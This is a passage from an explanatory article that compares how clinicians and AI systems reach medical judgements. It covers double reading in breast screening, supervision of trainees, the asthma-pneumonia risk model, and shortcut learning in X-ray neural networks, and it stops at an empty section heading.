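# How clinicians and AI systems process information differently, and what this means for checking AI in medicine

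## How do clinicians check one another's work?

Clinical artificial intelligence (AI) is software that estimates a patient's risk, marks a suspicious area on a scan or drafts a medical text. Hospitals often rely on a clinician to review its output before it affects a patient. In *Clinician in the loop*, Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026) trace this kind of oversight to engineering and argue that it cannot serve as a failsafe. Yet it looks familiar to doctors because clinicians routinely check one another's work. For example, a second radiologist may read the same scan, a senior doctor may review a trainee's plan, or a specialist may give a second opinion. Each practice works because of certain facts about the people involved, which must be identified before anyone can assess whether the same check would work on a machine.

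### A second reader of a scan

Breast cancer screening has unusually good data on double checking because the programmes record each reader's verdict and follow the women afterwards. In England, two readers must look at every mammogram (an X-ray of the breast). According to the national programme's guidance, *Breast screening* (updated in 2024), the readers should have any earlier mammograms the service holds, and they see a note of any symptoms the woman reported. Each reader decides whether to recall her for further tests. If they disagree, a third reader or a small panel can make the final decision, which is called arbitration. The software can hide the first reader's verdict from the second, but the case paperwork sometimes reveals it.

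Norway uses a finer scale, with two radiologists independently scoring each breast from 1 (normal) to 5 (high suspicion of cancer). If either gives a 2 or more, they discuss the case and bring in a third colleague if they cannot agree. Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues (2022), in *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*, examined the records of 487,118 women. Screening found 3,024 cancers among them, and in 23% of those cases one of the two radiologists had scored the images as normal. A single radiologist would presumably have missed many of the cancers in that 23%.

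Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, studied 99,013 mammograms from the southern Netherlands, each read by two readers. The second reader did not see the first reader's verdict, and every woman whom either reader flagged went for further tests. The first readers found 616 cancers. The second readers found another 82, and they also recalled 530 women who turned out not to have cancer (false positives).

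Two standard measures describe this trade-off. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the test detects, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test correctly clears. In the Dutch sample, 866 women had a cancer that was found at screening or in the roughly two years afterward. Screening found 704 of these cancers, including six that a supervising radiologist caught after both readers had cleared the women, so its sensitivity was 81%. Of the remaining 98,147 women, screening recalled 2,858, so its specificity was about 97%. Because few of the women screened have cancer, false positives still outnumbered the cancers found by four to one.

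When one reader's suspicion is enough for a recall, as in the Dutch programme, a second reader raises sensitivity and lowers specificity. Arbitration recovers some of the specificity but cannot raise sensitivity, because an arbitrator who sees only flagged cases cannot find a cancer that both readers missed. Arbitration can also dismiss a cancer that a reader flagged. The Norwegian radiologists dismissed 30,242 women after discussion, and 117 of them were diagnosed with breast cancer within two years. Coolen and colleagues add a caveat about the Dutch figures, which is that a radiologist who knows a colleague will look at the same images may read differently from one who works alone.

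### A senior doctor supervising a trainee

A supervisor sees both the case and the colleague who handled it, whereas a second reader may never meet that colleague. Huda, Faden and Goldszmidt (2017), in *Entrustment of the on-call senior medical resident role*, studied night shifts at two teaching hospitals in Ontario, each of which admitted 15 to 20 medical patients a night. The senior doctor on these shifts was a resident, a qualified doctor still training in a specialty. A junior (a medical student or first-year resident) examined the new patient and worked out a list of problems and a plan. The senior resident assessed the patient at least briefly, listened to the junior present the case, and asked about the gaps. The senior then told the junior what to change in the admission note and made sure that the orders for the patient's care matched the full list of problems. In the morning, the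 attending (the fully trained physician in charge) also heard the case.

Huda and colleagues also recorded that, on busy nights, some senior residents did not assess the patient at all, or dictated the plan without checking what the junior had understood. The researchers saw both habits as threats to safe care.

How closely a supervisor watches depends on the trainee. Medical educators describe five stages of independence: only observing, acting under direct supervision, acting under indirect supervision, acting independently, and supervising others. In *Factors Affecting Entrustment and Autonomy in Emergency Medicine*, Santen, Wolff and colleagues (2018) asked attendings and residents at one American training programme how attendings decide how much independence to give. Attendings considered the mistakes they had seen a resident make, how well the resident presented a case, how confident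 the resident seemed, and the resident's year of training. They stepped in sooner when the patient was very ill. Much also depended on the attending's temperament. Residents said that some attendings hovered over every case, while they hardly saw others. The study was small, based on four focus groups, and did not test whether supervisors trusted the right people.

### A specialist giving a second opinion

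*Outcomes of second opinions in general internal medicine* defines a second opinion as a fresh evaluation of a diagnosis or treatment by a second, independent doctor from the same field. A specialist giving a second opinion may see the patient in person or work from the history and chart alone, as *Predictive factors of diagnostic and therapeutic divergence in a nationwide cohort* notes. A sign that the first doctor failed to look for may be missing from the chart.

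Clinicians often disagree when they check one another's diagnoses. In *Patient-initiated second medical consultations*, a systematic review of opinions that patients sought for themselves, the second doctor confirmed the diagnosis in 50–57% of cases, changed it in 13–15%, and made it more precise in others. Surgeons' diagnoses of spinal conditions were confirmed at a similar rate. In *Second opinion for degenerative spinal conditions*, the second diagnosis matched the first in 257 of 485 patients (53%). Disagreement was less common for cancer diagnoses. *Clinical value of second opinions in oncology* reports 13 changes serious enough to alter treatment among 120 cases, five of which came from re-reading scans made elsewhere.

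These rates do not measure how often doctors are wrong. Patients mostly ask for a second opinion when nobody has explained their symptoms or when treatment has not worked, so the cases are harder than average. And when two specialists disagree, that alone does not show which of them is right.

### What this checking relies on

All three practices depend on what reviewers can assume about a colleague. The seven conditions below are inferred from these practices and are not an established list. *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025), an essay on security and error, states parts of several of them.

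1. The reviewer recognises errors like their own. Schneier and Sanders observe that life experience lets people guess where others will slip, usually at the edge of what they know. Clinicians have more than general experience to go on. English mammography readers take part in reviews of cancers that screening missed, and the senior resident on a night shift was doing the junior's job a year or two earlier.

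2. The reviewer infers ability on easy tasks from ability on hard ones. An attending who has watched a resident stabilise a collapsing patient does not go on to check whether the resident can take a pulse. Schneier and Sanders add that human mistakes cluster, so that one error in a subject is a warning of others nearby. The attendings whom Santen and colleagues interviewed fell back on year of training when they did not know a resident, which makes sense only if doctors acquire their skills in roughly the same order.

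3. The reviewer can ask for reasons. On the Ontario wards a correct plan was not enough, and the senior resident also had to find out whether the junior understood it. A second reader working blind has no such conversation, though the Norwegian radiologists do when their scores differ.

4. The reviewer can read hesitation. People who are out of their depth often say that they don't know, as Schneier and Sanders point out, and a supervisor can pick up a good deal before it comes to that. Emergency attendings gave more freedom to residents who seemed assertive and confident, and took a poor oral presentation as a sign of poor judgement. A confident resident can of course be wrong.

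5. The reviewer judges separately. A second verdict adds little if it copies the first. Human reviewers meet this condition only in part, as de Vries, Staff and colleagues (2023), in *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, found when they analysed 83,265 Scottish screening cases. There the second reader could choose to look at the first reader's opinion. Second readers agreed more often when the first reader had more experience than they did, and less often when they were the senior partner. The records did not show who had actually looked. The researchers found no link between agreement and the number of cancers detected, but some pairs of readers had shared too few cases to rule one out.

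6. The colleague stays much the same from week to week, and learns from correction. *The Attending of the Day (“The Pretending”)* quotes a description of supervision as, in part, the "ability to anticipate a doctor's strengths and weaknesses". Nobody could anticipate them if last month's performance were no guide to this month's. One attending told Santen and colleagues that he or she would supervise a resident "much more" after seeing that resident make mistakes. English mammography readers compare their recall and detection rates with those of their peers every year, and a reader with poor results may have to retrain.

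7. The reviewer, or the institution behind the reviewer, can hold the colleague answerable. Each English reader's results carry a personal code that the director of breast screening can look up, and the two are expected to discuss the figures annually. The prospect of blame affects the reviewer too. A resident in the American focus groups thought that attendings allowed less leeway when they feared a complaint or a lawsuit from the family.

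### The kinds of clinical AI, and where the human stands

Most clinical AI now under discussion uses machine learning, which means developers fit its behaviour to data instead of writing rules. Toro-Tobon and colleagues distinguish three kinds.

A risk score estimates how likely a future event is. For example, one uses a hospital patient's electronic health record to estimate their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An image model classifies or marks medical images. Toro-Tobon and colleagues imagine one that flags a thyroid nodule on ultrasound as highly suspicious when the doctor performing the scan takes it for a harmless cyst. A large language model (LLM) is trained to predict text and can answer questions or draft documents, such as a reply to a patient's message for the doctor to edit. These tools also receive different amounts of outside scrutiny before use. Regulators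 treat diagnostic image software as a medical device, but hospitals often build risk scores themselves without regulation, and many of the LLMs in use are general-purpose products that no medical regulator has assessed.

Sensitivity and specificity apply to these systems as they do to radiologists, but somebody has to choose the balance between them explicitly. An image model typically produces a likelihood that an abnormality is present. A healthcare manager interviewed for *Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems* (Macrae, 2024) stressed that people then set the threshold above which a case counts as abnormal. A lower threshold catches more disease but produces more false positives. A clinician who sees only "abnormal" or "normal" can't tell how close the case was to the threshold.

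Hospitals also have to decide when a person reviews an AI system's output. Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*, distinguish two main arrangements. With a human in the loop, a staff member reviews each output before it takes effect. For example, a nurse or doctor decides how to respond to an alert about a deteriorating patient, or reads a drafted message before sending it. The quality of this review can be hard to assess from the outside. If a clinician barely edits a draft, the draft may be accurate, or the clinician may have shown automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it.

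With a human on the loop, the AI acts first and people review selected actions afterwards. For example, a model might start standard follow-up calls to high-risk patients, with staff checking a sample of cases later, or an automated telephone system might talk to patients and pass certain conversations to a nurse. This depends on the system escalating the right cases and on staff finding mistakes in time to correct them. Poursoltan and colleagues do not regard this approach as a more advanced stage that every hospital should work towards, and they expect many uses to keep a human in the loop permanently.

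Teaching hospitals already use something close to both arrangements with their trainees. On the Ontario wards, the senior resident reviews the junior's plan during the night, and the attending hears it the next morning, after the patient has had several hours of treatment.

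## How do clinicians and machine learning systems reach a judgement?

Suppose a 70-year-old woman arrives at an emergency department short of breath. She has asthma and has been coughing for three days. Her chest X-ray shows a pale patch low in the right lung, which could be pneumonia (an infection of the lung), fluid caused by heart failure, or a collapsed section of lung. A doctor, an image model and an LLM might all conclude that she has pneumonia. Each would reach that conclusion by a different process, and the ways doctors check one another assume the process a doctor uses.

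### The clinician

Doctors start guessing at a diagnosis almost at once. In the 1970s, researchers watched doctors interview people playing patients and asked the doctors to think aloud. *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research* (Schmidt and Mamede, 2020) recounts that the doctors formed one or a few hypotheses early on, then looked for information to confirm or refute them. Medical students did the same, but the experts had better hypotheses. Later research attributed this to the experts' knowledge rather than to any special way of reasoning. The early studies also found that a doctor's success on one case did not predict success on another, even within a specialty. This weakens an assumption behind supervision, that someone who handles a hard case well can be trusted with an easier one.

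A doctor's first guesses at a diagnosis come from memory. Psychologists call a doctor's stored picture of a disease an "illness script". It links the circumstances that make the disease likely, the fault in the body, and the signs and symptoms that follow. *Using script theory to cultivate illness script formation and clinical reasoning* (Lubarsky, Dory and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a young woman who clutches the left side of her head and says that her headache started slowly. These cues bring migraine to the doctor's mind, mostly without conscious effort. The doctor now expects severe, throbbing pain and sensitivity to light, and asks about them. If the answers fit, the doctor may assume that other typical features are present without asking. But a fever does not fit migraine, so it brings to mind a second script, for brain abscess, and the doctor starts looking for findings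 that would distinguish the two.

The doctor seeing the breathless woman would probably think of pneumonia, heart failure and an asthma attack, and ask questions based on those guesses. The doctor might ask whether she has had a fever, and whether she gets more breathless lying flat and her ankles have swollen, as often happens in heart failure.

Smith, Hill and colleagues (2014), in *Diagnostic Reasoning across the Medical Education Continuum*, asked 50 people how they would work out whether a patient's breathlessness came from heart failure, pneumonia or emphysema (lasting lung damage, usually from smoking). Ten people took part at each of five levels, from premedical students to experienced faculty. Second-year residents stated the most if-then rules, an average of 12.4 per disease against 9.6 for faculty. Faculty instead matched the patient to a typical story, and they mentioned the patient's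 history far more often than tests or the physical examination. They also used disconfirming cues, such as the absence of an expected sign, more than residents did. One faculty member recalled a woman who had all the classic signs of pneumonia, but in July, which was "the wrong season". The doctor went back to the chart, noticed that her pulse did not match her temperature, and diagnosed *Legionella*, an unusual cause of pneumonia. Most participants came from one academic training system, and they described how they diagnose rather than diagnosing patients.

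Reading the X-ray also begins with a quick impression. Diagnostic eye-tracking research often uses a theory that Nodine and Kundel proposed in 1978. As *How visual search relates to visual diagnostic performance* outlines it, the radiologist first compares the whole image with a mental map of normal anatomy, then examines the suspicious areas, then decides. Experts can pick out abnormal images in about a quarter of a second, though not reliably. Schmidt and Mamede put their accuracy at around 70% after a fifth of a second. *Spotting lesions in thorax X-rays at a glance* compares this skill to recognising faces, because lungs and ribs, like eyes and mouths, always appear in the same places.

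Experts also learn what to ignore. *Expertise development in volumetric image interpretation of radiology residents* describes one theory, in which a radiologist looking for lung disease on a CT scan ignores healthy lung tissue and concentrates on abnormal tissue.

Many psychologists distinguish this fast recognition from slow, deliberate reasoning. In their view, fast recognition produces hypotheses and slow reasoning tests them. Schmidt and Mamede report that doctors use both, and that the balance varies with how complex or troublesome the case seems.

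Testing a hypothesis often means getting new information from other people. In *Using Video Ethnography and Stimulated Recall Interviews to Describe the Diagnostic Process*, Manojlovich, Cassady and colleagues (2025) fitted 11 emergency physicians with head cameras, recorded about 24 hours of their work, and later interviewed them about clips from the recordings. The doctors said that patients did not always describe their symptoms fully, and that building trust helped them say more. Relatives' photos and videos sometimes showed a symptom more clearly than words. Some doctors listed all the diagnoses they were considering so that neither they nor the next doctor would miss something. When unsure, they preferred to wait and learn more, but crowding sometimes prevented this. These are the doctors' own accounts of their thinking, from a single hospital system. For the breathless woman, waiting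 might mean comparing her X-ray with last year's, ordering a blood test for heart failure, and examining her again in an hour.

### The image model

A computer stores the X-ray as a grid of pixels, each with a number for its brightness. Most image models are neural networks, which pass these numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic. The arithmetic uses adjustable numbers called weights.

In one common design, the convolutional network, the first layer slides a small window across the image, perhaps three pixels by three. At each position it multiplies the nine brightness values by nine weights and adds up the results. One set of weights might give a large total wherever a dark area meets a light one, and so pick out edges. The next layer does the same with the first layer's totals. Later layers respond to larger patterns, such as the curve of a rib or a hazy texture. These patterns,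 called features, emerge during training rather than being chosen by developers.

The last layer combines the features into one total, *z*, and a standard formula turns *z* into a score between 0 and 1:

*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*z*))

A total of 0 gives a score of 0.5, a total of 1 gives 0.73, and a total of −1 gives 0.27. Suppose the woman's X-ray scores 0.27 for pneumonia. Staff will see a warning if their hospital has set its threshold at 0.2, but not if it has set it at 0.5.

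Training sets the weights. Developers collect many X-rays and label each one, for example as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia", often using a radiologist's report. The weights typically start as random numbers. For each image, the training program turns the score *p* into a penalty, which is −ln(*p*) if the label is "pneumonia" and −ln(1 − *p*) if it is "no pneumonia". If the woman's X-ray is labelled "pneumonia", a score of 0.27 gives a penalty of 1.31 and a score of 0.73 gives a penalty of 0.31. The program works out how a small change in each weight would affect the penalty, adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it, and repeats this over the whole collection many times.

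That penalty does not measure whether a feature makes medical sense. A feature that goes with the label for an unrelated reason (a shortcut) can reduce the penalty as much as a real sign of disease can. The labels also have faults. Sokol, Fackler and Vogt (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making*, point out that developers mostly train predictive models to mimic human decisions, so a model may reproduce doctors' mistakes along with their skill.

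Once the model is in use, its weights usually stay fixed until the developer updates it. It runs the same calculation on every X-ray and cannot request a side view or an older image. The woman's fever and her ankles do not affect the score unless the developers have added other inputs. The model also covers only the findings for which it has labels. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* estimates that covering all of medicine with yes-or-no models like this would take 50,000 to 150,000 of them, or more.

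### The large language model

An LLM works from text, such as a short note on the woman's age, symptoms, asthma and X-ray report. Software splits the note into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and converts each token into a list of numbers. The network then updates each list using the lists for other tokens, so the numbers for "patch" come to depend on nearby words such as "lung" and "X-ray". It then gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software selects one, often with some randomness, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation for each new token. Because of the randomness, the same note can produce different answers.

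The model's weights come from training on a huge amount of text. The model repeatedly predicts the next token, and the penalty is −ln of the probability it gave to the token that actually followed. Predicting medical text well requires the weights to capture a good deal about which findings go with which diseases. But the penalty depends on how well the predictions match the text, whether or not the text is true.

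Developers then train the model further on feedback. They collect people's ratings of alternative answers and adjust the weights to make answers like the preferred ones more likely. When a problem has a checkable answer, as in mathematics, they can also reward the model for a correct final answer. Many recent LLMs produce long intermediate text before they answer, which this kind of training encourages. For the breathless woman, the text might list pneumonia, heart failure and asthma, compare her findings with each, and select one. Each new token becomes part of the input for the next, so the model can build on an earlier step or change direction.

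The LLM's written explanation reads much like a doctor thinking aloud, but it may not reflect the calculation that produced the answer. If the note does not mention the woman's ankles, the LLM can still produce a diagnosis. It generates a question about them only if its training has made one a likely enough continuation.

Many LLMs can also take the X-ray itself as input. The software cuts the image into small squares and converts each into a list of numbers, which the network processes alongside the text.

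### Surroundings and datasets

Tikhomirov, Semmler, McCradden and colleagues gave a general account of these differences in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2024. According to *Clinical Cognition in the Context of Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of their paper, they describe clinicians as "ecologically bounded". Clinicians have limited time, attention and memory, so they rely on a few cues that are informative in their surroundings and settle for a good enough decision. AI can process far more information, but it is "dataset-bounded", meaning it uses any feature that correlates with the labels in its training data, whether or not that feature is clinically useful.

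The symptoms listed on an imaging request, for example, are a cue from the surroundings that can change how sensitive a radiologist is to certain features, according to *Bridging the chasm between technology and clinicians* (2024), the University of Adelaide's press release about the paper. In the same release, Tikhomirov says that clinicians are encouraged to question what they have been taught, whereas an AI model cannot question its dataset in the same way.

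The contrast is conceptual, and parts of it are oversimplified. Contrary to the summary's claim that AI cannot disregard irrelevant cues, training often leaves a model with very little response to features that do not help it predict the label. Doctors are sometimes influenced by irrelevant cues. Schmidt and Mamede cite an experiment in which resemblance to an earlier case affected the diagnosis even when the two patients shared only an irrelevant detail, such as occupation.

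The contrast between clinicians and machine learning systems is more defensible as a claim about whether they learn why a finding points to a disease. Doctors can ask how a finding could be connected to a disease, and medical training encourages them to do so. Schmidt and Mamede describe studies in which some students learned the signs of a disease along with the mechanisms behind them, while others learned only the signs. After a delay, the students who had learned the mechanisms diagnosed new cases more accurately. An image model is trained only on images and labels, without explanations of this kind.

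Clinicians and machine learning systems can also differ in how they account for change over time. Sokol and colleagues imagine two patients with identical measurements at one moment, one getting worse and the other recovering. A model given only those measurements makes the same prediction for both, although one will soon need critical care and the other is ready to go home. Models that track changes over time exist, but Sokol and colleagues consider them underused.

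*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* argues that AI learns from populations and therefore cannot determine whether a particular patient fits the pattern, and that no technical advance can fully close this gap. But doctors also learn from other patients. Being able to find out more about an unusual patient is what helps them, and how far a machine can do this depends on its design.

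### The model that learned asthma was protective

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. One of the methods produced rules that people could read. Unexpectedly, one rule predicted that patients with asthma, like the woman, were less likely to die.

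Pneumonia patients with asthma really did die less often than pneumonia patients in general, because hospitals usually admitted them straight to intensive care and the treatment worked well. Caruana (2017) gave a second reason in a keynote talk, that people with asthma often seek care sooner. But a hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit might have sent these patients home without the treatment that had lowered their death rate.

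The models estimated the chance that a patient with asthma would die if she received the usual care, but a doctor deciding whether to admit her needs to know the chance that she would die if sent home. Hospitals usually admitted such patients, so the records contained little evidence about what would happen to them at home.

The project's most accurate models were neural networks. On one set of records, their AUC was 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. (AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived.) The researchers still decided not to use the neural networks on patients. They inferred that the networks had learned the asthma pattern too, and they knew ways to repair it, such as retraining without the asthma patients. But they worried that the networks might have learned similar patterns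 that nobody had noticed. For instance, if pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, a network might learn that pregnancy lowers risk.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues analysed 14,199 patients from the project, about 11% of whom had died. They used a type of model that adds up a separate contribution from each feature:

risk score = baseline + *f*₁(age) + *f*₂(asthma) + *f*₃(temperature) + …

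The model learns each *f* from the data as a curve that people can inspect, and it includes a few extra terms for pairs of features. It converts the total into a probability with the same formula the image model uses for its score. The baseline is about −2.2, or a 10% chance of death. An age of 70 adds almost nothing. A temperature above 41.5°C adds at least one point, and one point would raise the chance from 10% to about 23%. Asthma subtracts from the total, so the model would rate the breathless woman as safer to send home than an otherwise identical patient without asthma.

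The model is easy to read, and its AUC of 0.857 was slightly better than that of any other method in the comparison, including logistic regression at 0.843. Because asthma has its own term, a medical expert can delete that term or change it so that asthma raises the predicted risk.

The curves showed other suspicious patterns. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, perhaps because these patients too received earlier or more aggressive care. The model also predicted lower risk for patients with no recorded result for blood urea nitrogen, a test of kidney function. Caruana and colleagues suggest that doctors tend not to order the test for patients who look healthy. If so, the model was partly relying on doctors' impressions of their patients, which the missing results reflected.

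Testing the model on more patients from the same hospitals would not reveal the asthma problem, because the pattern holds for them too. Caruana (2022) noted in a later talk that a model gains accuracy on such a test by predicting the pattern. He added that the unrepaired model would suit a health insurer but needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. A doctor who saw only a low risk figure for the breathless woman could not tell that her asthma had lowered it.

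### Systems that ask questions and order tests

The contrast between surroundings and datasets applies best to image models and risk scores. In 2025 and 2026, developers have also been building medical systems called agents, which can gather information over several steps instead of answering once from a fixed input. An agent combines an LLM with software that can act on the LLM's output. The LLM might generate a question for the patient, or a request for a blood test or an old X-ray. The software carries out the request, or passes it to a clinician for approval, and adds the result to the LLM's input. The LLM then generates the next step. For the breathless woman, an agent could ask about her ankles, send her X-ray to an image model, request a blood test for heart failure, and drop pneumonia from its list of possible diagnoses if the results suggested another cause.

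This narrows several of the differences. An agent can seek new information, so it is no longer true that every AI system works without context. If it has access to the patient's record, it can compare today's measurements with yesterday's, which answers part of the objection from Sokol and colleagues. An LLM's training text also includes explanations of how diseases work, so an LLM can draw on more than a table of past patients and their outcomes. It could well explain correctly why asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. But the older problem can return if an agent uses the unrepaired pneumonia model as a tool, because it would receive the same misleadingly low risk estimate and might not question it.

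Agents still depend on what someone records. In an interview with Smith and colleagues, one faculty member described patients with emphysema. The doctor usually has to walk slowly beside them from the waiting room. Some smell of cigarettes, and often the spouse does most of the talking because the patient is out of breath. Little of this would reach an agent that reads typed notes. A camera and microphone would capture some of it, but not the smell.

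An AI agent can question some of its information, for example by flagging a blood result that conflicts with everything else in the record and requesting a repeat. But it usually can't trace a belief back to its source in its training data. Doctors have a milder version of this problem, since Smith and colleagues note that experts can struggle to explain how they reached a diagnosis.

Doctors and AI agents also learn from cases differently. Lubarsky and colleagues describe how a doctor's illness scripts change to include details of each new patient. An agent may save notes that affect how it handles later cases, but in most systems the underlying LLM's weights stay the same until the developer releases a new version. A supervisor can expect a resident to remember being corrected, but an agent may lose a correction when the conversation ends. An update from the developer can change the agent's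 behaviour in every hospital that uses it.

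## Do image models use the same evidence as radiologists?

A radiologist who reviews an image model's output usually sees the same image the model received, but the two may rely on different signs. A model can correctly identify a cancer without responding to the lump. One way to test what either relies on is to remove some of the information from an image. If the radiologist's or model's verdicts stay the same, that information was not needed.

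### Blurring mammograms

Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022), in *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis*, applied this method to breast cancer screening. They blurred 720 exams with a filter that weakens changes in brightness over short distances, such as those at sharp edges or tiny specks, and leaves broad areas of light and dark almost unchanged. They used nine levels of blur, from none to one that affected detail on a scale of about 4 mm on the breast.

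Ten radiologists read all 720 exams and decided whether each breast contained a cancer. Each radiologist saw each exam only once, at a random level of blur, because remembering a sharper version could have influenced a second reading. Five neural networks, with the same design but trained separately, processed every exam at every level of blur.

This left gaps in the radiologists' results, which Makino and colleagues filled with a statistical model. It gives the chance that a reader calls a breast cancerous, using the same formula that turns an image model's total into a score. Here the total is

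*z* = lesion type + exam + blur + reader

and the researchers estimated each term from the verdicts. The exam term allows for some cancers being more obvious than others, and the reader term for some readers being quicker to suspect cancer. The blur term has a separate value for each level of blur and each type of lesion. If it is negative, blurring makes a verdict of cancer less likely. The researchers also measured how well the verdicts separated cancers from other breasts, since a reader who calls fewer cancers overall may still tell the two apart. They compared radiologists and networks only with their own results on sharp images.

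The results depended on the type of lesion. Blurring made both radiologists and networks less confident about microcalcifications, tiny calcium deposits that appear as white specks and that radiologists often zoom in to see. It also made both worse at picking out the cancers. The radiologists got steadily worse under mild blurring and then levelled off, while the networks changed little at first and got worse as the blurring increased. Makino and colleagues could not tell from this whether the two used different features.

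Soft tissue lesions are larger, and include masses, areas that are denser in one breast than in the other, and places where the tissue looks pulled out of shape. Blurring these lesions had almost no effect on the radiologists, who didn't need the lost detail, but it made the networks less confident and less accurate. The radiologists could presumably see the blur, because earlier research found that radiologists notice it from about 0.4 mm, and the conclusion did not depend on the milder levels of blurring.

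The networks might have failed only because they had not been trained on blurred images. Such a difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it processes in use is called dataset shift. To check for it, the researchers trained new networks on blurred images. With microcalcifications, some of the loss remained, so the fine detail carried information that the networks could not replace. With soft tissue lesions, the new networks separated cancers from other breasts about as well as the original networks did on sharp images. The original networks could therefore have used other features for these lesions, but training on sharp images had led them to rely on the fine detail.

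In a second study, seven radiologists read 120 of the exams. When they judged a breast cancerous, they drew boxes around up to three of the most suspicious regions in each image of it. The researchers then blurred the inside of the boxes, the outside, or the whole image, and ran the original networks again. For soft tissue lesions, blurring only the outside impaired the networks about as much as blurring everything, while blurring the inside impaired them less. Much of the detail the networks used was therefore outside the regions the radiologists found most suspicious. For microcalcifications, the networks relied mainly on the boxed regions when the blurring was mild, but detail outside the boxes also mattered when it was stronger.

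When Makino and colleagues pooled the two types of lesion, radiologists and networks seemed about equally sensitive to blurring. The radiologists' trouble with blurred microcalcifications hid how little blurring affected them on soft-tissue lesions. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern within subgroups disappears or reverses in the combined data.

Nobody has established why the networks depended on fine detail in soft tissue. In their preprint, Makino and colleagues (2020) hypothesised that networks rely on a lesion's borders, while radiologists make more use of its bright interior. Blurring removes the borders but leaves the brightness. If they are right, such a network could fail in women with dense breasts, whose tissue often obscures the borders. They did not test this hypothesis, and the published version omits it. The hypothesis also does not fit easily with the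 second study, because a lesion's borders should mostly fall inside the boxes, unless the boxes were too small. The preprint also described the fine detail as "spurious", but the published version does not.

Only 62 of the 1,440 breasts in the study were malignant, and about 30 of those had soft tissue lesions. A second network design gave the same conclusions, but both designs came from the same research group and date from around 2019. The study is good evidence that a network and a radiologist can agree on a mammogram for different reasons, though other image models may differ from radiologists less, or in other ways.

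### How a model learns a shortcut

Unlike a shortcut, a dispensable feature can still be related to the disease. Pneumonia X-rays show how a model learns a shortcut.

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) combined X-rays from two American institutions. At Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, 34.2% of the images had a pneumonia label, against 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Based on the published counts, a model that predicted the overall pneumonia rate of about 10% for every image would have an average training penalty of 0.33. If its features distinguished the two hospitals, and it predicted 34.2% for every Mount Sinai image and 1.2% for every NIH image, the penalty would fall to 0.22 without the model using any information about the lungs. Training therefore tends to strengthen features that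 distinguish the hospitals.

Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify which hospital an image came from, and it was correct for more than 99.9% of the images from these two hospitals. One clue was the small marker that labels the left or right side of the body.

The pneumonia network trained on images from both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same hospitals. Ranking patients by hospital alone, without using the X-rays, gave an AUC of 0.861. On images from one hospital at a time, where recognising the hospital couldn't help, the network's AUC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. It was 0.815 on images from a third source, in Indiana.

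Only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia, so that figure is imprecise, and the three sources also labelled their images differently. An experiment by Zech and colleagues gives firmer support. They drew new training sets with 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. When both hospitals had the same rate, the network did about as well in Indiana as on test images from those two hospitals. When pneumonia was roughly ten times as common at one hospital as at the other, the network did better on the two hospitals' test images but not on the Indiana images.

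Shortcuts can also come from doctors. Dermatologists sometimes draw on the skin around a mole before they remove it. Winkler and colleagues reported in 2019 that a skin cancer classifier approved in Europe had learned to associate these markings with melanoma. Makino and colleagues put the resulting rise in false positives at 40%. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* reports that harmless moles received a more serious classification when there were markings next to them. It also suggests that doctors may mark the more suspicious lesions more often. If so, the classifier was partly relying on a doctor's opinion, much as Caruana's pneumonia model relied on the opinion reflected in missing blood tests.

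During the COVID-19 pandemic, several research groups reported networks that detected the disease accurately on chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such networks from similar data. The 408 images with COVID-19 came from a public collection drawn largely from figures in scientific publications, and the 112,120 without it came from the NIH. Any difference between the two sources, such as the style of the markers on the X-rays, therefore predicted the label perfectly. The networks did well on new images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain.

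DeGrave and colleagues then edited the images to find out what the networks were using. Heat maps, which colour the regions that most influenced a score, had highlighted the side markers, so the researchers swapped the markers between an X-ray with COVID-19 and one without. The total *z* rose by 13.85 for the healthy patient, enough to take a score from 0.001 to 0.999, and fell by 5.63 for the patient with COVID-19. Swapping random patches of the same size usually had much less effect. In another X-ray, moving the collarbones and shoulders to the top edge, where they tended to appear in the COVID-19 images, raised *z* by 6.57. These numbers come from single examples, but they show that a change with no medical meaning could reverse a network's classification.

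The researchers also tried a better dataset, in which images with and without COVID-19 came from the same region of Spain. Networks trained on it still did well on their own test images and badly on images from elsewhere. Simpler networks had the same problem. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* warns that shortcuts are not limited to particular network designs and that more data does not necessarily help.

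Data can shift even within one hospital. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, tested a COVID-19 network on two sets of patients from one institution. Its AUC was 0.76 on the first set, which ended in February 2021, and 0.67 on the second, which ran until January 2022. This drop does not prove that the network used a shortcut, since the disease and the patients may also have changed. But the drop is one reason for hospitals to keep monitoring a model after they start using it.

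### Information that radiologists do not perceive

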